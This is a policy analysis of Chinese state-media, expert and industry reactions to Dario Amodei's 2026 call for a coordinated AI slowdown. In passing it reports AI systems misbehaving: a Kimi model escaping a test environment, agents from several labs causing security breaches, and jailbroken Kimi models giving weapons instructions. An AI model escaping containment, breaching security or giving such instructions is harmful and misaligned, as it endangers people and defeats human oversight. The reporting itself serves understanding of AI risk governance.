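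Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser writing in The Straits Times, made a similar point from the Western side. He thought the arguments for export controls might be sound, but considered it unrealistic to call China a "grave danger" and "militarily existential" and then expect it to negotiate. The US-Soviet arms talks offer Amodei some support, because they show that hostile powers can agree on limits without first lifting every restriction. The two countries signed their first agreement in 1972, while a Western embargo on advanced technology for the Soviet bloc was still in force. However, they had roughly comparable arsenals, whereas Amodei wants to negotiate from a lead.

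### The China Daily editorial

China Daily's editorial of 14 September treated Amodei, Altman and Musk as a group. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes the three aims the editorial attributed to them: to blunt China's progress in AI, to win favourable policies at home, and to keep investors keen on American AI. Only the first aim concerns China, since American companies would have the other two even if China had no AI industry.

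The editorial presented the slowdown call as a continuation of earlier US restrictions. It said Washington's curbs on chips and machinery had failed to prevent competitive models such as DeepSeek's and Kimi K3, so the restrictions were now moving to software. This account fits Amodei's request on distillation, but it fits the slowdown call poorly because he first asked American companies to slow down.

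The editorial was right that Amodei wanted an alliance, since he openly asked companies to coordinate. But its phrase "coordinated play" suggests that he, Musk and Altman had planned their agreement in advance. Musk replied within hours, and Altman said that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks, but competitors can agree in public without having planned it. Musk also said that research would not slow, which suggests that the three had not settled what they were agreeing to.

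China Daily also joked that the three companies seemed to be founding a club and drafting its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Although the newspaper distrusted the American companies, it wanted a deal with the American government. According to The Straits Times, the editorial said that China and the United States should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", and it welcomed the AI safety talks that the two governments had planned before the Trump-Xi summit on 24 September. Tom's Hardware also quotes the editorial as saying that treating AI as a zero-sum race makes it harder to manage the risks together.

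### What the ministries said

Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on the same Monday that AI matters to the well-being of all humanity, and asked all parties to develop it openly and inclusively. He said "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance.

According to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), published on 18 September, Guo was answering a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage in AI would threaten American national security. He was therefore probably objecting to fear of China rather than fear of AI, although foreign reports, and Qi in the Global Times, presented his remarks as a reply to the slowdown call. He neither denied that people could lose control of AI nor said that Americans had invented the danger, and his remarks do not commit the ministry to any version of the containment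 view.

A harsher official comment is less well sourced. Stan, citing the Global Times of 14 September, writes that the commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence of an American drive for "technological hegemony". If so, the ministry condemned an American executive's personal essay as though it were government policy. But the Reuters and Bloomberg reports on the Chinese reaction, both published in The Straits Times, don't mention the comment. Neither does Qi's article two days later, which quotes Guo instead. Only days earlier, during the dispute over distillation, the ministry had accused Washington of seeking a monopoly, so a reporter could have wrongly linked a remark from that dispute to the essay. The comment is too uncertain to treat as the Chinese government's response to the essay.

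### The experts in the Global Times

The Global Times also published a news report on 14 September that quoted three researchers. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms industry commentator, called Amodei's proposal groundless and hostile, according to Stan. He mainly argued that Amodei was inconsistent in accepting that pacing will eventually require China's cooperation while wanting to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance, noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, the Shenzhen roboticist, said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilization, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business.

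Liu explains a commercial advantage of alarming language but does not claim that the alarm is false. The same explanation would apply to a Chinese company that told Beijing the same thing. Three days later, the Russian state outlet Sputnik repeated Xiang's adjectives in a headline, *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026).

By 16 September the newspaper had to explain why, if American calls for a slowdown were a plot to stay ahead of China, American leaders were rejecting them for the same reason. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, had just said that the country would lose its edge under a moratorium. In an article based on three interviews, Qi argued that both camps want the same thing. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, thought the officials wanted to uphold American hegemony, while the companies wanted to stop competitors from closing the gap.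 "No company will actually slow down," he said. Li Yong, the trade researcher, described the slowdown talk as a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage. Zhou Mi, from an academy linked to the commerce ministry, blamed American zero-sum thinking, in which whoever gets ahead will push the others down.

These experts were right that both American camps want to stay ahead, and they gave a plausible reason for American anxiety. Qi cited the 2026 Stanford AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7 percent. But if calling for a slowdown and refusing one are both treated as containment, almost nothing an American says about the pace of AI could be evidence against the charge. Ma's prediction that no company will slow down is more useful because it can be checked against what companies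 do.

The Friday article in Global Times is the longest and has the most evidence. It argues that a company that believed in slowing down would do so, and that readers can judge Anthropic by its spending. Anthropic had committed $35 billion to the computing company Lambda, $45 billion to Nscale, more than $100 billion over ten years to Amazon, and about $1.25 billion a month to SpaceX. OpenAI, which had endorsed pacing, had released GPT-6 Astra early that month. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, hoping to raise $100 billion at a valuation of about $2 trillion, and Amodei's essay appeared the day after news of those plans.

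Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, suggested that the essay would let Anthropic present any slowdown in its revenue as responsible leadership. China Daily had said that the companies wanted to keep investors excited, whereas Zhang's theory is that Anthropic was preparing investors for disappointment. Both explanations are guesses about motive based on timing.

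The spending is better evidence, but it does not show that Amodei was insincere. He proposed that companies slow down together, with evaluators to check, because he thought a company that slowed down alone would only lose its place to others. Someone who wants every company to slow down can keep spending until the others agree, but someone who only wants rivals to slow down would spend in the same way. Anthropic has since done a little to help outsiders tell these two motives apart. Amodei reported in November that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators and had taken first steps towards the rules he wants Congress to pass. Evaluators do not slow a company down by themselves, but they make it easier to notice if the company breaks a promise.

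In the same article, Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University, argued more generally that strict rules would slow the leading companies less than their competitors, because large companies can afford safety tests and outside audits and newcomers can't. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry obtains rules that protect it. The article also cited David Sacks, a former White House AI official, who had accused the companies of the same thing. His agreement shows that the suspicion isn't unique to China. Nor is it necessarily about China, because high compliance costs would hurt a small company in California as much as one in Hangzhou.

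Wang Peng, of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, says in this article that nobody can leave China out any longer, because it supplies more AI to the world, and more openly, than any other country. Zaobao's summary shows that the Global Times commentary of 13 September had used almost the same sentence. Wang may have repeated the newspaper's line or helped to write it, and in either case his statement is not independent support for the commentary.

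### The argument as a whole

The replies differ in how much danger they admit:

| Date | Who replied | What they grant about AI risk | Version of the containment view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Global Times commentary | Loss of control is a problem for all humanity | Middle |
| 14 September | China Daily editorial | Some risks are too large for either country alone | Middle, plus commercial motives |
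| 14 September | Guo Jiakun | Nothing either way | None |
| 14 September | Global Times news report | Liu Shaoshan takes the long-term risks seriously | Middle, in Xiang's remarks |
| 16 September | Qi's experts | Zhou says no country can handle AI's challenges alone | Middle; Li comes close to the strong version |
| 18 September | Global Times investigation | "Legitimate safety concerns" need global discussion | Middle, mostly commercial |

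None of these texts lays out a complete argument, but together they supply one:

1. Amodei wants a slowdown only as far as the American lead allows.
2. He also asks for measures that would slow China in particular, and he expects them to widen that lead.
3. Protection from runaway AI requires China's cooperation, which such measures make less likely.
4. The companies calling for a slowdown have not slowed down, and they would profit from rules that burden their competitors.
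5. The main purpose of the call is therefore to preserve the American lead.

Amodei's words support the first two premises. He also agrees with half of the third, since his plan ends in coordination with Beijing. He justifies the restrictions by arguing that China would otherwise overtake any country that slowed down, and would be less careful. This reasoning is open to attack. Shultz objects that Amodei gave no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about alignment, and that OpenAI had just disclosed six more cases of worrying behaviour by its own models. Two days after the essay appeared, China published an updated safety framework that included one of his main concerns. Bauschard adds that Amodei's plan could create a danger of its own, because an overwhelming American lead might make China think it was running out of time to act, and tempt it to act while it still could.

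The premises show that Amodei wants America to stay ahead, but the conclusion is still too strong. Someone who wanted only to keep America ahead could have asked for tighter chip controls without calling for a slowdown. Trump and Johnson rejected a slowdown because they also want America to stay ahead. The slowdown is the part of the plan that would burden American companies, and a wish for American dominance doesn't explain why Amodei added it. The Chinese writers' explanation is that established companies want rules to keep out newcomers and a good story for investors. If they're right, though, the main purpose of the call is profit, and containing China is a side benefit.

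Chinese officials and state media said much less about Amodei's military argument. The experts in the two later articles concentrate on markets, rules and hegemony, and Guo, who was asked about national security, answered in general terms. ABC Color compares this with Beijing's usual response to criticism of its military spending, that China's development threatens nobody and Washington wants to hold it back. That response does not ease the main worry of an American who fears AI-driven drones.

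### Chinese and English coverage, and how high the charge went

On AI risk, the state press seems to have been milder toward Chinese readers than foreign ones. The Global Times made its concession about loss of control in Chinese, and the Reuters account in English left it out. The English text was gentler on relations with America. China Daily, which writes for foreigners, appealed for cooperation, while Zaobao's summary of the Chinese commentary contains no such appeal.

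Distrust of Anthropic also appeared in Chinese-language writing outside the state press. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a widely shared post of 13 September by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu feared that a few companies would keep the best AI for a tiny minority, and he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply it openly and cheaply. In the passages Zhang translates, he worries about who will own the technology and does not mention the US lead in AI or a plot against China.

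The phrase "Cold War playbook" comes from the Global Times, as both Reuters and Zaobao report. Alberto attributes it to Xi Jinping, which is a mistake, or at best a loose way of saying "China". The People's Daily website did republish the tabloid's news report, under the tabloid's name. But the Reuters and Bloomberg accounts cite no senior leader who made the charge, and no commentary by the People's Daily or Xinhua, the state news agency. Neither does Qi, who would have had every reason to quote one and whose most senior Chinese source is Guo. Foreign reporters could have missed a commentary in either outlet, so this is only modest evidence that the leadership held back. The leadership would have had a reason to do so, because Xi was due to meet Trump ten days after the editorials appeared.

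## What do Chinese scientists, policy scholars and AI companies say?

Most of the well-known Chinese scientists who talk publicly about advanced AI accept that people could lose control of it. On 2 December 2026, three senior experts discussed the American calls for a slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong, and none of them backed a slowdown. Press accounts do not report that any of them accused the Americans of trying to contain China. Policy scholars make that accusation more readily, while the heads of Chinese AI companies have said a lot about chips and little about slowing down.

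### How expert opinion shifted from 2021 to 2024

In the late 2010s only a small group of Chinese scientists worried about AI safety, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). In 2021 Gao Wen and Huang Tiejun, two of the country's best-known computer scientists, and five co-authors published an early paper on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. They described how such a system could improve itself until it far surpassed human intelligence, and Sheehan quotes their conclusion that without countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic".

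Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds the paper muddled in places. For example, the seven propose using evolutionary algorithms, which improve programs by variation and selection, to give machines human values, but call this extremely difficult a paragraph later. Still, the paper's worries are familiar from Western research: nobody can see how a model reaches its answers, its software and hardware may fail, and it may escape control.

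Zhang Bo helped found AI research in China in 1978 and now heads Tsinghua University's AI institute. In a 2022 speech, he said that researchers had expected to lose control of machines only once the machines were about as intelligent as people, but had already lost it while the machines were still rudimentary. He meant that nobody could reliably control neural networks, and his main example of present harm was fraud using faked video and audio.

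The release of ChatGPT late that year brought more people into the discussion. In June 2023 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory, held a full day of talks on the safety of frontier AI. Andrew Yao began to speak about the danger more often and more urgently. He has a Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Sheehan calls him perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China.

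Zeng Yi and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who had moved to Tsinghua, signed a one-sentence statement urging the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published it in May 2023. That October, Yao and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar of technology policy, co-wrote a paper on extreme risks with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They warned that unchecked progress could end in human extinction, and asked big technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

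In March 2024 Yao also signed a joint statement on red lines that developers should not cross, as did Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese model developer Zhipu (now also known as Z.ai). Two months later Zhipu became the first Chinese company to sign the safety commitments that leading AI companies made at a summit in Seoul.

Unlike the pause letter of March 2023, which Zeng and Huang both signed, none of these documents calls for a general slowdown. Scientists who signed these documents but not the letter could therefore oppose Amodei's plan in 2026 without contradicting themselves.

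By July 2024 the experts disagreed mainly about urgency. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Gao described AGI as a distant possibility. Yao and Zhou Bowen, the new director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wanted research to shift urgently towards safety.

The Carnegie Endowment thinks Western forums and statements helped cause this change, because eminent Chinese figures took part in them and so made AI safety a respectable concern for policymakers at home, though still a lesser one than growth. Contact with Western safety advocates therefore made Chinese experts more interested in AI safety. That would be surprising if most of them had seen the advocates as agents of containment, although much of the contact took place before Chinese models became competitive.

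### Different remedies for the same danger

The scientists who take loss of control seriously disagree about what to do. In 2023 Zeng wanted a pause of more than six months. Huang, who chairs the Beijing Academy, no longer relies on the idea of a pause. In mid-2025 he said that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for fear that it is too sharp. In the same interview he showed no regret about signing the pause letter and credited it, implausibly, with the long wait for GPT-5. He has also said that people should invest as much in responding to AI's risks as in developing it, though his own academy has not done much safety research.

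Zhou has proposed an "AI-45° Law", under which a system's safety and capabilities should improve equally, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. Taken literally, the rule would force developers to slow down whenever safety research could not keep up. Zhou's remedy is more safety research, and his laboratory does some of the best Chinese work on testing models for dangerous abilities.

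Zhang Bo argues that a machine needs some freedom and initiative to become intelligent, so people cannot have both full intelligence and full obedience. He thinks no amount of research would fully remove this conflict. He expects people to lose control of any machines that surpass human intelligence, and he wants such machines restricted. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells safeguards for AI systems, so he has a commercial reason to emphasize the danger. Chinese critics say Anthropic has a commercial reason to do so too.

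Logogram considers it unlikely that these remarks are aimed at foreign audiences, because most come from Chinese-language speeches and articles that nobody promoted abroad. It is more likely that some experts talk about catastrophe to look farsighted, especially those who took up the subject recently. That is hard to say of Huang, who was already writing about machines that outgrow the human brain in 2015.

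### The Hong Kong forum of December 2026

Amodei and Altman each published an essay on 30 November 2026. Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed its next frontier system's pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. It wanted to protect its model weights better, clean up training data and fix more than 18,000 internal security problems. He also proposed a legal limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies deploy new capabilities, and a US safety body with the power to block unsafe jumps. Altman said that OpenAI had slowed its internal work too, "at a real competitive cost".

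Two days later, the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum met at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The South China Morning Post reported on the discussion, and Free Press Journal and Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, repeat its account.

Gao, who sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, said, "Development is paramount." He did not want restrictions that hinder AI "simply because of one concern or another", and thought regulators should work on making systems trustworthy. But he made an exception for systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.

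That exception could be broad. The panel spent much of its time discussing recursive self-improvement and agreed that the industry was already dealing with it. A system that builds its own successor may well exceed the limits its designers set, and might change its goals. Gao could therefore support restrictions on much the same systems that Amodei wants to slow down. But Gao would let development continue until a system shows one of these traits, while Amodei would limit the pace beforehand.

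Gong Ke, who directs an institute for AI development strategy, objected to the people making the request. He wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace of AI, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation, and called AI an engineering system that people build rather than an uncontrollable force of nature. He also wanted developers to be required to report incidents.

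Aviation is a good precedent for incident reports, but it also supports Amodei's side. A regulator must certify a new airliner before it can enter service, however strong the demand. Amodei's waiting period and blocking power are closer to certification than to a pace set by the market. Market forces are also an odd remedy for vested interests, since they include the investors and customers who reward whoever releases a model first.

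Xue, who moderated the session, warned that the companies behind the leading models might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits set for it. This remark is the hardest to reconcile with Gao's proposal, because if he is right, a regulator who restricts only the dangerous systems may identify them too late. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that Xue thought self-improvement had already begun in the industry, but preferred continuous attention to how models behave over a general slowdown.

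Gong's phrase about vested interests is the closest any of the three came to the containment view in these accounts, but it would fit an executive who wanted to protect profits as well as one who wanted to protect American power. The panellists also hoped for cooperation with Washington. Gong wanted the two governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report to each other.

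### Scholars who see strategy or commerce

Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua, argues in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (Fu, 2025) that American efforts to block China's technology have damaged cooperation just when people need it to control AI. She describes two levels of Chinese concern about AI, the risks of today's applications and those of future systems, and adds geopolitical interference as a third. She recalls telling Henry Kissinger in 2019 that if China and the United States used AI against each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand".

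She criticizes American policy but does not accuse safety researchers of serving it. She speaks warmly of Bengio's international report on AI safety, although the two disagreed about open models. He worried that bad actors would misuse them, and she replied that openness helps people find weaknesses sooner. A reader could accept everything she writes about American restrictions without holding even the weak version of the containment view.

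Dong Ting, of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, argues in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025) that warnings of extinction have not united the world because countries compete to define the risk. Nobody can yet prove which danger is greatest, so assessing AI risk turns into "strategic gamesmanship". In Dong's account, American talk of existential risk from frontier models makes Silicon Valley companies look like both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. European talk of ethics suits Europe's experience in regulating data.

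Dong applies the theory to China as well as America. In Dong's account, the Chinese slogan that AI safety is a "global public good" serves to challenge Western dominance. Dong denies that this makes the dangers unreal, and still wants technical research and practical safeguards. The theory explains why each government emphasizes certain risks, but not which risks are serious. It also explains some individuals' warnings poorly. Dong begins with Hinton's 2025 speech in Shanghai, where Hinton again warned that AI might threaten human survival. Hinton had left Google two years before, so it is hard to see what strategic or corporate advantage he gained from the warning.

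Xiao Qian, a colleague of Xue's at Tsinghua's AI governance institute, shares the concern about AI safety but doubts those raising it. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, May 2026), she wrote that AI could cause disasters no country can handle alone. She was most worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons, but also feared that during a crisis one government could mistake a malfunction in another's AI for a deliberate attack. Drawing on her experience of unofficial talks, she reported that Chinese and American experts had similar concerns. She asked Washington not to view every question about AI as one of "technological containment".

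In September she told the Global Times, in an article that People's Daily Online republished, that Amodei's proposals had a commercial motive. She said Chinese open-weight models were challenging Anthropic on cost, performance and appeal to developers around the world, so he wanted to protect his company's advantage by restricting Chinese companies' access to American models and technology. This is a reasonable explanation of the measures against distillation, which directly protect Anthropic's product. It explains the slowdown less well, especially since Anthropic delayed its own next model by six weeks, which a company under pressure from cheaper competitors would not normally do.

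Other scholars stress American power. Liang Huaixin, a national security researcher, said in Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) that the demands were "framed as about AI safety" but showed a wish to preserve the American advantage. Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University, says three successive US administrations have treated China as their most important competitor in AI. She predicts more pressure on Chinese models would backfire, because Chinese developers would stop trying to catch up with closed American models and would instead compete on different terms.

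Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that when people in Washington repeated Amodei's case for a larger lead to her, she asked how far ahead was far enough. Nobody had a clear answer. Her argument, which does not depend on anyone's motives, is that fear of losing leads Americans to believe weak evidence that China is catching up, and so to keep postponing the moment when they feel safe enough to slow down.

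If she is right, a sincere advocate of a slowdown could help bring about the outcome that the containment view predicts, in which restrictions on China continue and the slowdown never comes. The obvious response is to specify how large a lead would be enough. An advocate who said that controls would loosen once the lead exceeded twelve months, for example, would be much harder to accuse of wanting permanent superiority.

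### What company heads have said

The clearest rejection of a slowdown from inside a Chinese AI company came from an engineer. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* mentions a DeepSeek employee who worked on the company's V4.1 models and rejected the idea of pacing. This is probably Liu Shengyu, since the employee cited distrust of Anthropic and OpenAI, as Liu did in a post on 13 September. The report does not quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. It says that Chinese developers released 16 models in one month while Amodei was urging restraint, and that DeepSeek was close to raising $12 billion. These figures show that the companies did not slow down, but not what their leaders think of the danger.

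Zhipu has the longest public record on safety. Zhang Peng signed the red lines in 2024, one of which was that no AI should improve itself without human approval and help. In the autumn of 2025 he said superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, was too vague to put a date on. Liberal.gr's *«Δύσκολο» το να επιτευχθεί η Τεχνητή Υπερνοημοσύνη μέχρι το 2030* quotes his guess that by 2030 AI might surpass people in one or more fields but still lag in many others. By November 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*. That is a striking ambition given the 2024 pledge, though it need not break the pledge if people approve and supervise the training.

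Elon Musk predicted in June 2026 that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable model in early 2027, and Tang Jie, Zhipu's other leading figure, replied that it "won't take that long", according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 model broke out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026, and CNA reports that the company did not answer a request for comment. In September, researchers got two Kimi models to give detailed instructions for making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations. Moonshot responded by opening an internal review of its safety measures, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un model chinez de IA a oferit instrucțiuni pentru arme biologice*.

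Alibaba's leaders mostly discuss the shortage of computing power. Eddie Wu, the chief executive, has warned that it could get worse over the next two years. In January 2026 people from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu said publicly that China had only a slim chance of catching up with the United States, and partly blamed American chip controls. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) cites an analyst who thought these remarks were really meant to lobby Beijing to let the companies buy Nvidia's chips.

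None of these reports quotes the head of DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu or Alibaba on whether frontier development should slow down. Some of them may have said something the foreign press missed. Silence would also be normal, since Sheehan notes that Chinese executives are less eager than American ones to shape public debate. The lack of quotes is therefore poor evidence that they share the state press's suspicion or that they secretly agree with Amodei.

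### Why accept the risk and reject the slowdown?

Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy for the consultancy Trivium, thinks that China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. That is her summary in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. The named experts mostly fit it, though they stress different parts:

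| Expert | Danger from advanced AI | Slowing down | American motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng Yi (2023) | As serious as climate change | For a pause | No accusation |
| Huang Tiejun (2023, 2025) | Serious | Signed the pause letter, later preferred better defences | No accusation |
| Gao Wen (2021, 2026) | Catastrophic without countermeasures | Against, except for certain systems | No accusation |
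| Xue Lan (2023, 2026) | Could include extinction | Prefers attention to models' behaviour | No accusation |
| Gong Ke (2026) | Needs strict rules | Against letting executives set the pace | Vested interests |
| Fu Ying (2025) | Needs US-China cooperation | Not discussed | Blocking China's technology |
| Dong Ting (2025) | Real, but shaped by those who define it | Not discussed | Strategic, like everyone's |
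| Xiao Qian (2026) | Too large for one country | Not discussed | Commercial and strategic |

The accusations come mostly from international relations and policy scholars, while computer scientists tend to argue about methods. This may partly reflect what each group gets asked, since reporters seeking comment on Amodei's motives will not necessarily call a computer scientist.

Being behind the frontier is another possible reason to reject a slowdown. Soha's *AI khiến nhân loại diệt vong là trò bịp bợm* reports that some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories regard extinction as a "luxury" worry, because they still trail the Americans by months or more. The same article quotes Zilan Qian's suggestion that people in American laboratories may see dangerous behaviour that their Chinese counterparts have not yet encountered. If so, Chinese concern should grow as Chinese models improve. There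 is a little evidence that Chinese researchers expect AI self-improvement to matter. In September 2026 a group from leading universities and technology companies published "The Last AI Built by Humans", which describes self-improvement as a goal as well as a risk. According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026), the report sets out how AI could come to improve itself without human intervention.

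Distrust matters most among people who would otherwise be open to a slowdown. Xiao might take the idea more seriously if it came without restrictions on China, or from someone who did not compete with Chinese companies. Gao probably would not, because his objection, that development comes first, would apply just as well if a Chinese scientist proposed the slowdown.

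## How widely is the containment view held in China?

No published survey appears to have asked people in China whether Western AI safety advocates want to hold their country back. Pollsters have asked about AI's benefits, regulation and, at least twice, an AI pause. One researcher has tallied Chinese media coverage of Western warnings, and journalists have interviewed engineers. None of this measures how many people hold the containment view, but some of it shows how Chinese readers received Western safety arguments before state newspapers attacked Amodei's essay in September 2026.

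After those attacks, anyone answering a poll could guess which opinion was safe to give. Evidence from before them is therefore a better guide to what people themselves thought, though it can't show how they reacted to the slowdown proposal.

### Chinese coverage of four Western essays

The most systematic evidence comes from a GovAI fellowship project described in AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026). The researcher collected 61 mainland Chinese sources on four essays, all of which predict superintelligence within a few years. Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" argues that the United States should keep its dominance through an AI version of the Manhattan Project. "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states may deter one another from building superintelligence. "AI 2027", by Daniel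 Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a race between the United States and China. Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026) surveys the dangers of powerful AI and names the Chinese Communist Party as one of the threats.

The first two essays drew 13 and six Chinese articles, and the other two drew more than 20 each. Most of the sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views. The researcher estimates that coverage of "AI 2027" reached more than a million readers, as did coverage of Amodei's essay, while coverage of the other two essays reached hundreds of thousands. Discussions on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, were especially popular. Those about Amodei's essay had nearly 280,000 views.

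About 52 of the 61 sources (85 percent) took no position on what they described. AI Era, a WeChat account with millions of followers, accurately summarized Amodei's essay the day after it appeared and called him "gentle and elegant", although he was already a leading advocate of chip controls.

Only 43 percent of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays. It came up in 60 percent of those covering "AI 2027" and 18 percent of those covering Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology". Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the Communist Party. A headhunting firm's translation replaced the Party's name with "large state entities", and AI Era cut everything about China from its timeline of "AI 2027".

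The researcher thinks contributors and editors probably made these cuts themselves, because all four originals were freely accessible in China and some sources discussed the passages about China. Fear of the censors is one likely motive. Another is that readers of technology news are more interested in technology than in geopolitics.

These results count against the idea that Chinese readers generally see Western AI safety writing as a political weapon. Aschenbrenner openly wants American dominance, so his writing would have been an ideal example for an editor who wanted to expose safety talk as a cover for containment. Yet the second wave of articles about him came a year after publication, when his hedge fund was making money. State media showed little interest in the essays. The Paper, a state outlet, picked up two of them, and a state-backed think tank discussed a third. The researcher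 concluded in May 2026 that China had no coherent, state-led narrative about transformative AI.

But the cuts also weaken this evidence, because most Chinese articles about Amodei's essay presented him as a man worried about technology and left out the rivalry that might have made readers suspicious. Their neutral tone shows that the warnings were acceptable on their own, but it doesn't show that readers would have accepted them alongside a demand for American superiority. In September the Global Times, by contrast, emphasized the export controls.

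A neutral summary is also weak evidence of what its writer believes, and a million readers is a small audience in a country with more than a billion internet users. None of the four essays was mainly a call to slow down, so the study tests only how technology media received warnings about AI. In September, Amodei both gave warnings and called for a slowdown.

In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on existential risk with two eminent Chinese scholars, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. A Chinese commentary that appeared on several sites emphasized his concerns and his proposal for a treaty like the Cold War nuclear agreements. This suggests that an American could still ask for limits on AI without a Chinese commentator automatically calling it a trick, even though Chinese models were already competitive by then. But one commentary is weak evidence, and the Chinese scholars' participation probably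 helped the panel's reception.

### Online anger at Anthropic

Anthropic had a worse reception in February 2026, when it accused Chinese companies of distillation only weeks after the respectful coverage of Amodei's essay. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* found that Chinese commentators saw the complaint as a political attack made in bad faith. Many used the phrase "the thief crying thief" (贼喊捉贼), because Anthropic had trained its own models on internet data without asking the owners. The technology outlet 36Kr suspected that the company was invoking a Chinese threat to help itself in a dispute with the Pentagon.

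That dispute also amused people on Chinese social media, mostly for its irony. After Anthropic refused to let the military use its models without restrictions, the US government threatened to label it a supply-chain risk, as it had done with the Chinese company Huawei. Anthropic was resisting its own government over safeguards, which does not fit the idea that it simply serves American power.

Some of the distrust goes back to early 2025, when Amodei defended export controls in an essay about DeepSeek. Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* reports that many members of WeChat groups for leading Chinese engineers, product managers and investors thought he was not entirely wrong, but had left out important facts and was being small-minded. One engineer complained that Amodei, Altman and the heads of other American AI companies were all calling for restrictions on China.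 These complaints were about trade policy, and the report is based on what one newsletter writer read in a few private groups.

The anger was much stronger in September 2026, after the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote that he did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. The responses Zhang read on Zhihu, on the social network Xiaohongshu and under the post itself overwhelmingly supported Liu. Some people called Anthropic "techno-fascist" or "barely human", and others dismissed Amodei's talk of major risks as tired alarmism. Huxiu, 36Kr and the state-owned Yicai covered the post sympathetically. Zhang thinks the Chinese people who know the American AI community best are starting to conclude that its only motive is anti-Chinese ideology.

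If Zhang is right, the middle version of the containment view, and perhaps the strong one, was spreading among the people who build Chinese AI. But people who comment on a DeepSeek employee's post are likely to admire DeepSeek, and nobody has compared them with readers who didn't comment. A reader could also share Liu's worry about who will own powerful AI and still think Amodei's fears are sincere. Most of the comments Zhang describes are about Anthropic and OpenAI and don't mention other Western safety advocates, such as Hinton or Bengio.

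### What engineers told reporters

No one seems to have surveyed a representative sample of Chinese AI researchers about American motives, and the closest substitute is journalism. For *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik*, Lin (2026) interviewed Chinese engineers and AI safety specialists after Amodei's essay appeared. She reports that many people in China thought his proposal was self-serving and reflected US-China rivalry, but that the loudest complaints came from state media and nationalist commentators.

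The people Lin interviewed said they knew about the existential risks, but for the moment they saw loss of control as a specifically American problem and cared far more about catching up with American models. Lin also mentions that agents from both American and Chinese laboratories had caused a series of security breaches over the previous two months, so the view of loss of control as an American problem was already a little out of date.

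Kwan Yee Ng, of the Beijing AI safety consultancy Concordia AI, told Lin that from a Chinese perspective Amodei's request looked hypocritical, because he supported the export controls that were already slowing China down. People can make this complaint about fairness without believing that his real purpose is to preserve the American lead. Ng's firm works on AI safety, so people can evidently be concerned about the technology and still be irritated with Amodei.

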